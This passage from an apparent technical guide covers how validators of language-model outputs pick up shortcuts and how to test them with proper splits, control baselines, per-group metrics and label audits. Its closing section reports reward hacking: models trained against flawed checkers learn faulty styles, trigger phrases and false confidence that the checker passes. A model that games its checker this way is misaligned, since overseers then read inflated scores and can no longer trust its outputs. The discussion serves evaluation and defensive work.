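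Ravuru and Srivastava first applied this to MNLI, a dataset in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns, and the procedure kept ten. The ten included heavy word overlap between the two sentences, which correlates with "follows", and negations such as "never", which correlate with "contradicts".

The next step is to test whether a trained classifier depends on the pattern. One language model rewrites a text to remove the pattern without changing the right label, and another checks the rewrite. In an audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the right label. The researchers then measure how much the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls. Removing word overlap lowered it by 11 to 15 percentage points. The test confirmed that BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns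 and that RoBERTa, a related model with stronger pretraining, depended on six.

The pattern with the strongest statistical link failed the test for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not mean that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this example is doubtful because removing the pattern lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, more than removing some confirmed patterns did. The pattern occurs in only 1% of the contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases.

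A pattern that the test confirms may be legitimate evidence rather than a shortcut. In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the test confirmed all ten patterns, and the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are fair evidence of a toxic comment. The test can establish that a classifier depends on a pattern, but a person has to decide whether the classifier should depend on it.

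The same idea works for validators. A developer could cut the padding from a long faulty answer but keep the false claim, then recompute the metrics and see whether the fault probability falls. A large fall would suggest that the validator depends on length.

### Dropping or masking the feature

The simplest remedy is to remove the shortcut metric from the validator's input. This assumes that the other metrics do not carry the same information and that the removed metric does little to help detect faulty outputs.

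Borah, Pylypenko and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Spurious Correlation in Classification*, trained BERT to distinguish texts originally written in German from German translations of Spanish. The translations mention Spanish places more often, a difference in topic rather than language. Replacing names with general tags lowered accuracy from 0.92 to 0.89, so names seem to explain only a small part of the classifier's success. But the software that found the names missed more than half of them in a hand-labelled sample, so the true share may be larger.

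Removing more information lowers accuracy further. When Borah and colleagues replaced every word with its part of speech, accuracy fell to 0.78. To measure how much topic alone could reveal, they sorted the texts into topics automatically and always chose the more common class within each topic, which was right up to 62% of the time. They recommend using this "topic floor" as the baseline instead of 50%.

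### Matching and reweighting

A developer can keep all the metrics and change the mix of training examples so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Each example gets the weight

w(z, y) = P(z) · P(y) / P(z, y),

where z is the shortcut, y is the fault label and P(z, y) is the share of examples with both values. The table applies this to the 1,000 answers from the example of the new prompt, before the prompt changed.

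| | Answers | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, faulty | 160 | 0.40 | 64 |
| Short, faulty | 40 | 3.40 | 136 |
| Long, sound | 160 | 1.60 | 256 |
| Short, sound | 640 | 0.85 | 544 |

After weighting, 20% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones are faulty, so length alone no longer predicts faults. But the 40 short faulty answers now carry two-thirds of the weight of all the faults, which makes the 200 faults only about as informative as 82 equally weighted ones. Matching loses even more data, since keeping 40 answers of each kind discards 840 of the 1,000. It also raises the fault rate to 50%, so the developer then has to recalibrate the probabilities.

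Both methods assume that the developer knows the shortcut and has examples of every combination. Ravuru and Srivastava used the patterns they had found to form such groups automatically, then compared several remedies on the online comments. Classifiers trained on these comments tend to treat a mention of an identity, such as a religion or race, as a sign of toxicity. The table gives accuracy in the worst of 16 groups, one for each combination of label and identity mentioned.

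| Training | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Balanced groups, only the last layer retrained | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Worst-group loss | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| Patterns erased from the internal representation | 65.4% | 64.6% |

Balancing the groups worked best and lowered BERT's average accuracy only from 92.6% to 91.0%. The causal test contributed little to the method's success. Leaving out one pattern that failed a stricter version of the test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by 1.2 points, less than the standard deviation of 1.9 points between training runs.

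On MNLI, the same remedy did no better than plain training. The best method there combined reweighting with a small model that learns only the shortcuts. It raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test that penalises reliance on word overlap. RoBERTa gained only four points because plain training had already brought it to 74.5%. On film reviews, where the causal test had confirmed none of the patterns, accuracy was 92.1% with plain training and 91.9% with balancing.

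### Regressing the nuisance variable out

Another remedy is to subtract the part of each metric that a nuisance variable predicts, as Althoubi did with length and words of doubt. If the fitted line for length l is a + b·l, the residual of a metric m is

m′ = m − (a + b·l).

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) corrects uncertainty scores for length in this way, and fitting the line requires no fault labels. The method assumes that the scores vary roughly linearly with length. It also assumes that length is not fair evidence of faults, because using the residual discards any information length gave about real faults.

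*Confound-leakage* (Hamdan, Love and colleagues, 2023) showed that regression can also add information about the nuisance variable to the metrics. Suppose a metric is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.50 in one question set and 0.52 in another. Regressing out the question set subtracts each set's average, so the values become −0.50 and 0.50 in the first set and −0.52 and 0.48 in the second. The averages are now equal, but each value occurs in only one set, so a decision tree can identify the question set by separating, for example, −0.50 from −0.52.

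This could explain how Bera and colleagues' validator recognised question sets even though they had scaled each metric separately within each set. One of their metrics, the entropy of the meanings of five samples, can take only seven values. Scaling turns these into a different seven numbers for each question set.

Leakage from regressing out confounds can have a large effect. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to detect attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from speech recordings of 126 people, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the AUROC to 0.86, although removing information would normally lower it. When they shuffled the speech features, which destroyed any real link with the diagnosis, and regressed out only the depression score, the AUROC was still 0.84. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*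 reports a smaller gain after the same kind of correction and also attributes it to leakage.

A developer can run the same check by shuffling the metrics, regressing out the nuisance variable and fitting the validator. An AUROC clearly above 0.5 on held-out data suggests a leak. An AUROC near 0.5 does not rule out a leak, because shuffling can also destroy the pattern that causes it. Hamdan and colleagues found no leakage with linear models, so logistic regression is the safer validator after regressing out the nuisance variable. They suggest matching as an alternative but warn that it can discard difficult cases and make the test result look too good.

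### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a validator can do badly on a small group without much penalty. Worst-group training instead looks for the settings θ that minimise the largest group loss:

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where L_g is the average loss in group g. If the outputs in use are any mixture of the same groups, with shares q_g, their average loss is Σ q_g L_g, which cannot exceed the largest L_g. A change in the share of long sound answers, like the one after the new prompt, would then do limited harm.

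The guarantee assumes that the groups cover the cases that will occur and that each group's loss stays the same. It also requires enough reliable labels in the smallest group. If people had mislabelled 6 of the 40 short faulty answers, worst-group training would put the most weight on fitting those errors. In Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison, the version of this method they tested raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on the comments by 8 points, while balancing the groups raised it by 13.

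A related method that needs no groups trains a model once, gives extra weight to the examples the model got wrong, and trains again. With BERT, this reduced accuracy on SNLI, a dataset similar to MNLI, from 80.1% to 75.4%. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use it on the comments because BERT made too few training errors, about 3%.

### Collecting counterexamples

The developer can also add cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong label, such as short faulty answers and long sound ones. This assumes the new cases resemble real ones in other respects. Finding them can take a lot of labeling. In the example, only 40 of the 680 short answers are faulty, so a developer would need to label about 1,700 more to find another 100 faulty ones.

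Making counterexamples takes less work than finding them. A language model can pad a sound answer without adding claims, or cut a faulty answer down to its false claim. Someone then has to check that the edited answer's label is still correct. The base model may also give edited text different probabilities from text it wrote itself, which would create a new shortcut if most of the edited answers had the same label.

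Pathak and colleagues report that training on plausible altered examples has made classifiers more robust, but they give no figures. Ravuru and Srivastava used their rewrites only to test classifiers, so their results do not show how much training on such rewrites would help.

### Whether simple features suffice

Shortcuts are easier to remove from a simple validator with few metrics, and some recent work suggests that such a validator loses little accuracy. *A Novel Differential Feature Learning for Effective Hallucination Detection and Classification* (2025) found that its detector did about as well on dialogue with 1% of its features as with 80% of them.

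Lee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for simple classifiers. They gave three language models pairs of texts, one truthful and one false, and trained probes on the hidden states. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights had an average AUROC of 0.952 on three datasets, and none of twelve more complex designs scored higher. A small neural network came within 0.002 of logistic regression in every test, so allowing a curved boundary between true and false texts made almost no difference.

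They describe the signal as a shift in the average hidden state. Projecting the hidden states onto the line between the two group averages gave an AUROC of 0.834, and removing that direction reduced the AUROC to 0.499. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the direction gives the two groups the same average. The best-fitting logistic regression then gives every metric a weight of zero, so it would have failed whatever the signal was.

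Length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.610, and regressing it out changed the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.003, so length does not explain the result. But true and false texts written for a dataset can also differ in wording. In a small test on 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated, the direction learned from the pairs had an AUROC of 0.477, no better than guessing. For checking a model's own answers, training on such answers matters more than choosing between a simple and a complex classifier.

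## How to test a validator before relying on it

A test score depends on how closely the test data resemble the outputs the validator will check. For example, Lee and colleagues' method for separating true from false texts failed on model-generated answers. A developer should therefore decide what the validator will be used for before choosing the test data.

### Splitting the data

A random split scatters closely related outputs across the training and test sets. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) works out how often this happens when there are ten answers to each question and 25% of the answers go into the test set. A question stays on one side only if all ten of its answers land there, so the chance that it appears on both sides is

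1 − 0.75^10 − 0.25^10 ≈ 0.944.

If answers to the same question appear in both the training and test sets, a detector can score well by memorising which questions the base model tended to get wrong. Keeping all the answers to a question in the same set prevents this. Splitting by question and splitting by answer produce training and test sets of nearly the same size, so readers can't tell from the published totals which method the researchers used.

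Different questions can also share a subject. When Tong and colleagues split ScientistQA at random instead of keeping questions about the same person together, the AUROC of their key-phrase method rose by 0.025 on the full set and by 0.009 on the "known" subset. These gains are small and may be partly due to the change in evaluation method, since the random split used a single test set and the split by person used cross-validation.

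Other splits simulate specific changes in use. Training on data from January to September and testing on data from October to December would expose a shortcut such as the stock disclaimer that an older base model added to its answers. A split by time is usually the closest to real use, but several things may change at once. Holding out one source, base model or fault type at a time helps find the cause of a drop in performance.

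Alansari and colleagues used this approach, changing the dataset as well as the language. Changing the dataset sometimes helped. For most models, validators trained on the Arabic version of TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore, another Arabic dataset, than validators trained on HalluScore itself. A low score on a new source may only mean that the source is difficult, so it is important to compare the result with that of a validator trained on that source.

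*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends tuning every detector on one dataset and testing it on another, even if the detector needs no training, because its settings may suit only the first dataset. In the paper's tests on RAGTruth, detectors tuned on one task and tested on another performed close to chance.

A new base model can produce different faults. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of the automatic checkers used to reward language models during training. One such checker rejected 68% of a weak model's faulty answers but only 17% of a stronger model's.

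A developer might split the data by fault type, for example by training a customer support validator on wrong dates and invented policies, then testing it on missing safety warnings. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) does something similar with changes to images, sorting them into two artificial groups and one natural group so that the test changes differ in both kind and severity from those used for calibration.

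### Precision when faults are rare

Suppose a validator catches 80% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. If a share π of all outputs is faulty, its precision is

0.80π / [0.80π + 0.05(1 − π)].

The table applies this to 10,000 outputs.

| Share faulty | Faults caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

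AUROC is the same in all three rows because it compares pairs of one faulty and one sound output, so the proportion of faults doesn't affect it. A validator that looks excellent on a benchmark with 20% faults could raise six false alarms for every fault it catches in use. To reach a precision of 50% when 1% of outputs are faulty, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.8% without losing recall.

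Fault rates do vary this much. In *HalluScan* (2026), small language models got 2.5% of commonsense questions wrong, 74% of open factual questions and 93% of a set designed to mislead them. Differences in the questions explain the variation in AUROC between these sets better than fault rates do, although the paper attributes much of it to fault rates. A fault rate alone cannot change the expected AUROC, but a low one makes the estimate noisier because it leaves few faults to rank.

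A precision-recall curve shows the effect of rare faults. It plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and random flagging gives a flat line at the fault rate. Average precision summarises the curve:

AP = Σ (R_i − R_{i−1}) · P_i,

where P_i and R_i are the precision and recall at threshold i. Suppose a validator ranks ten outputs by suspicion, and the two faulty ones come first and fourth. Precision is 1 at the first fault and 2/4 at the second, so AP is 0.75, and the AUROC is 0.875. With ten times as many sound outputs, spread through the ranking in the same way, the second fault comes 22nd. The AUROC is still 0.875, but AP falls to 0.55.

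A validator with low precision can still save more money than its reviews cost. In the earlier example, a review costs 2 euros and saves 20 if it finds a fault. In the last row of the table, 575 reviews would cost 1,150 euros and save 1,600. This assumes that reviewers stay careful through long runs of false alarms, which they may not.

Engineers at Meta abandoned an earlier alarm system because they had to keep adjusting its thresholds by hand. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe its replacement, GATE, which checks each day's data for corruption before the company retrains its recommendation models. GATE checks input data rather than individual outputs, but false alarms are a problem for both kinds of validator. The models have tens of thousands of features, many of them closely related, such as whether someone watched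 a video for one, two or five seconds. One harmless change can make hundreds of them look unusual. GATE groups related features and averages their deviations, so that a large group doesn't count as hundreds of separate warnings.

Shankar and colleagues judged the system mainly by its precision at the threshold that catches 90% of bad days. They report an average improvement of 2.1 times over an existing method, with a gain of 2.9 times on the first dataset and 1.3 times on the second. Bad days were unusually common in the second dataset, at 44% to 59% depending on the definition, so raising an alarm every day would have achieved that same precision. Each dataset covered only about 30 days. Under the strictest definition, the first had about five bad days, so reaching 90% recall meant catching all of them. The measured precision therefore depends heavily on the bad day that the method scored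 as least suspicious.

### Risk, calibration and error bars

If the system withholds flagged outputs, the developer needs to know how many faults remain among the rest. A risk-coverage curve plots the fault rate of the accepted outputs against the share accepted. In the first row of the table, the system accepts 8,000 outputs, of which 400 are faulty, so withholding 20% of the outputs cuts the fault rate from 20% to 5%. Withholding outputs at random would leave it at 20%. If the curve stays well above zero when the system accepts very few outputs, some faults are among the outputs the validator rates safest.

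A change in the fault rate also spoils calibration. If the metrics still behave as before within the faulty and sound groups, the developer can correct each fault probability by adjusting its odds:

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)],

where π is the old fault rate and π′ the new one. When the rate falls from 20% to 1%, a fault probability of 0.50 becomes 0.04. The correction would fail after a change like the new prompt that lengthened sound answers, because the metrics themselves then behave differently.

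The developer can estimate π′ from the share of outputs flagged, but small errors matter. With a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the estimate is

π′ = (share flagged − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05).

If 1% of outputs are faulty, the validator flags 5.75% and the formula correctly gives 1%. If the false-alarm rate has risen unnoticed to 6%, the validator flags 6.74% and the formula gives 2.3%. Labelling a random sample of new outputs is a safer way to estimate the fault rate.

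Error bars depend mainly on the number of faults in the test set. If a validator catches 16 of 20 faults, the 95% interval for its recall runs from 58% to 92%. With 160 of 200, it runs from 74% to 85%.

Several answers to the same question provide less information than the same number of independent answers. For N answers in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within groups, an average is about as precise as one from

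N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. At that level, 800 answers to 100 questions are worth about 170 independent ones. To allow for this, the developer can draw whole questions at random with replacement, recalculate the evaluation measure, repeat this a thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results.

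An estimate of the fault rate in a whole batch needs an error bar too. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* trains a second model to predict how far such an estimate will be from the truth. This second model learns from simulated changes in other datasets. In one method, the researchers split the rows of a table at some value of one feature, then draw the test data and the new batch from the two halves in different proportions. Varying the proportions produces anything from no change to no overlap. They argue that ordinary cross-validation produces too little change to prepare the second model for real use.

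The most useful features came from classifiers trained to distinguish the test data from the new batch. A developer can also use such a classifier on its own. If it does no better than guessing, there is no sign that the new inputs differ from the test data. These simulations change only the mix of inputs, so the intervals may be too narrow if the base model changes or a new kind of fault appears.

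### Control baselines

A validator's score is hard to interpret without simpler models tested on the same split.

| Control | What a good result from the control would mean |
|---|---|
| Best single score, chosen on validation data | Combining metrics adds little, so the single score may be enough |
| Length only | Length predicts the labels, so the developer should check the labels of long outputs |
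| Question only | The validator may mostly be sorting questions, which is useful for routing but not for judging answers |
| Source only (dataset, month or base model) | The overall AUROC may mostly compare sources, so the developer should calculate it within each source |
| Shuffled labels | Information is leaking between training and test data, or the test code has a fault |

For the shuffled control, the developer should repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of metrics, with shuffled labels.

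*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports several such checks. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the detectors fell to chance. When they replaced the metrics with random numbers, the detectors stayed within 0.06 of chance, so beating chance by 0.03 in a test of that size would mean little. The researchers also corrupted the reference answers and confirmed that no metric changed, which showed that the right answer had not leaked into the inputs.

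To test whether a validator identifies questions, the developer should swap the labels of whole questions, so that each question's ten answers receive another question's ten labels. If the validator still beats guessing, it is identifying questions that appear in both the training and test data. Shuffling the labels of individual answers cannot reveal this, because it also destroys the link between a question and its labels.

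The base model must also have generated the test answers itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that feeding it prepared answers instead, a method called teacher forcing, inflated reported AUROCs by up to 0.43.

A published AUROC from another benchmark cannot replace these controls. *Mycelium* (2026) points out that benchmarks differ in how researchers obtained the outputs, which failures count as faults, and whether a label covers a whole answer or a few words.

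### Harmless and harmful edits

A developer can test a validator by making small changes to correct outputs. The validator's fault probability should rise when a change alters the meaning and stay about the same when it doesn't. Kanojia and colleagues tested translation quality estimators this way. Their harmless edits changed punctuation, capital letters and words such as "the", while their harmful edits included changing negation, deleting a word, replacing words with their opposites and leaving the sentence untranslated.

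The table gives average quality scores for translations from Russian to English, and each estimator's correlation with human ratings on ordinary translations.

| Estimator | Original | Harmless edits | Harmful edits | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoTransQuest | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| MultilingualTransQuest | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SiameseTransQuest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
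| OpenKiwi | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| SentSim | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.46 |

SiameseTransQuest correlated well with human ratings, but harmful edits did not lower its score on average, a flaw that an ordinary test would not have revealed.

MonoTransQuest also has failures that the averages don't show. In one example, randomly swapping the punctuation of a translation from Romanian lowered its score from 0.81 to 0.69. In another, replacing a translation with the original Russian sentence left the score at 0.83. Kanojia and colleagues suggest that the estimator treats two sentences in the same language as equivalent because it saw no such cases in training. OpenKiwi, a weaker estimator overall, caught untranslated Sinhala and Nepali sentences because it keeps separate vocabularies for the source and target languages.

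One proposed test ranks estimators without human ratings, using the gap between their scores for harmless and harmful edits. For Russian, the gap identifies the best two estimators but does not separate SiameseTransQuest from the two weakest, so it works better as an addition to human ratings than as a replacement for them.

### Injected faults

Injected faults can also provide training data for a validator that judges whole batches. Checks on the input data alone raise false alarms because a feature may change without affecting a model that doesn't use it (Biessmann, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2021, *Automated Data Validation in Machine Learning Systems*). In *Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box Classifiers on Unseen Data*, Schelter and colleagues (2020) instead learn how errors in the data affect the base model's accuracy.

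An engineer first writes programs that imitate likely errors, such as missing values, and applies them to labelled data that the base model was not trained on. The system runs the base model on each corrupted copy and records its true accuracy and the percentiles of its output probabilities, which describe how confident the model was across the batch. The system then fits a regression to predict accuracy from the percentiles. In use, it computes the same percentiles for an unlabelled batch and raises an alarm if the predicted accuracy is too low. The bank BBVA has published an open-source version, *PerformancePredictor*.

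*Learning to Validate the Predictions of Black Box ML Models*, by Redyuk, Rukat and colleagues, describes an early validator whose accuracy estimates were usually within about 0.01 of the true accuracy. They tested it with two base models on three datasets, using four kinds of change: outliers, missing values, swapped values and deliberate attacks. They left unfamiliar changes and combinations of changes to future work. Schelter and colleagues did test their method on errors that the engineer had not specified, and it still beat several baselines.

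Real changes may not resemble any that an engineer thinks of. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared many artificial changes with natural ones and found that no artificial change correlated highly with all the natural ones. Changes in brightness and some kinds of blur came closer than others. Similarly, in text, perplexity detected the faults that Ansari and Agrahari had planted much better than it detected natural ones.

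The type of validator also affects how well it generalises from artificial changes. On ten tabular datasets, *Performance Prediction Under Dataset Shift* (2022) found that predictors based on measures of how much the data had changed did not generalise to new domains. Models that predict the base model's errors did consistently better. Injected faults help a developer find what a validator misses, but the developer still needs natural faults to estimate how many it will catch.

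### Groups hidden by averages

Suppose 900 of 1,000 faults are in English answers and 100 are in Welsh ones. One validator catches 90% of the English faults and 30% of the Welsh, for an overall recall of 84%. Another catches 80% of the faults in each language. If their false-alarm rates are equal, a developer who looks only at the overall figures will choose the first, although it misses most Welsh faults.

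Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found large groups of this kind without knowing in advance what the members of each group had in common (*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*). They trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on images from a new hospital system. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images correlated at 0.86 with accuracy on new ones, so choosing the model that did best on familiar images seemed safe.

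The OODSelect method records which models classify each new image correctly, then searches for a set of images on which the correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the set is as low as possible. It found a set of 55,000 images, 77% of the new data, with a correlation of −0.60, meaning that models that were better on familiar data tended to be worse on these images. The set included more patients with certain conditions of the lining around the lungs.

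A search like this could produce a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used different models for the search and the final test. To check that the method had not simply picked out hard images, they also measured the correlation on the images that models most often got wrong, and it was weak.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of new data. Those percentages match the largest groups in which the correlation was about −0.3. That correlation shows only that models that were better on average tended to do somewhat worse in those groups, not that the best model did worst.

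These experiments tested base models, but a validator is also a classifier that developers tend to choose by its average score. Before the test, developers should list the groups that matter, such as languages, customers and types of question, and then report recall and false alarms for each. Recall for a group with only 20 faults will have a wide error bar, and if there are many groups, one will probably look bad by chance. Labeling new outputs from that group can settle whether the weakness is real.

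### Label errors and selective labelling

When faults are rare, even a few wrong labels can make a test misleading. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are faulty, and the people labelling them catch every fault but also mark 2% of the sound outputs as faulty. They would label 298 outputs as faulty, 198 of them wrongly. A perfect validator would flag only the 100 real faults, so its recall would appear to be 34%. Rechecking every output labelled faulty would remove most of these errors and take little extra work.

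The likely direction of labelling errors depends on who or what does the labelling. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers of mathematical answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct. Judge models more often err by accepting wrong answers, which hides faults from the test. Adding judges helps less than expected because they tend to make the same mistakes. One study Gupta and Joshi cite found that nine leading judge models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

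Once the validator is in use, it also affects which outputs get labeled. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are faulty, and the validator flags 150 outputs, 60 of which are faulty. If people review only the flagged outputs, the team can calculate the validator's precision (40%) but not its recall, because nobody sees the other 40 faulty outputs.

Retraining on these reviews causes further problems. Faults make up 40% of the reviewed outputs but only 10% of all outputs, so the new validator will overestimate risk unless the developer corrects for this. The new training data will also contain few or no examples of the kinds of fault that the old validator missed. If the developer treats unreviewed outputs as sound, the 40 missed faults will be labelled sound, and the new validator will learn to miss such faults too.

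The remedy is to also review a random sample of unflagged outputs. If the team reviews 10% of the 850, each label in the sample should count ten times in both testing and training. A sample of 85 would contain about four faults, which gives an estimate of 40 missed faults, but with a 95% interval of about 16 to 98. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 38% to 79%, so the team needs to collect such samples over many batches before relying on the estimate. Some training systems already send about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a second checker to estimate how often the first one rejects correct answers.

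### When outputs are selected or trained to pass

A validator's errors can become much more common when a system uses the validator's scores to choose between outputs. Suppose 1% of the base model's answers have a fault that always leads the validator to give them the lowest possible fault probability. If the system returns the first answer to each question, 1% of its answers have this fault. If it generates 100 answers and returns the one with the lowest fault probability, the chance that at least one has the fault is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, and whenever one does, the system will return a faulty answer.

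Training has a similar effect. Suppose the validator passes 70% of ordinary answers and all answers in a second style, which are always faulty and make up 1% of the total. In each round, the developer keeps the answers that pass and trains the base model to produce the two styles in the same proportions. After t rounds, the faulty style makes up

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.7^t)

of all answers, which is 26% after ten rounds and 93% after twenty. The share of answers that pass rises from 70% to 98%, so the validator's own figures would suggest that the base model was improving.

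The errors grow because they depend on something the base model can reproduce. Gupta and Joshi call such errors systematic and found that random errors do much less harm. In one experiment, reversing the rewards for 40% of the training questions lowered the model's score on a mathematics test only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar trigger that worked only half the time did not spread.

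Output metrics are vulnerable to the same process. Some training methods reward a model for agreement, meaning that it gives the same answer as most of its other samples. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 training steps, while the reward kept rising. Rewarding a model's confidence in its answers has also led to collapse in longer runs. A model can learn to be consistent and confident without being right, and a validator that relies on those metrics would then rate its faulty answers as safe.

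Systematic errors do not always spread during training. In one study, incomplete tests accepted some wrong programs, but such programs did not become more common over 800 training steps. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Retraining the validator on the outputs that fooled it helps for a while. In one case, retraining reduced the average number of wrongly accepted answers during training from 655 to 42, but a new search still found short phrases that made the retrained judges accept 9% to 31% of wrong answers.

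Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring missed faults and false alarms separately, on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training. The labels should come from people or from a test not used in training or selection, because a check that the system optimises against can fail in the same way as the validator.
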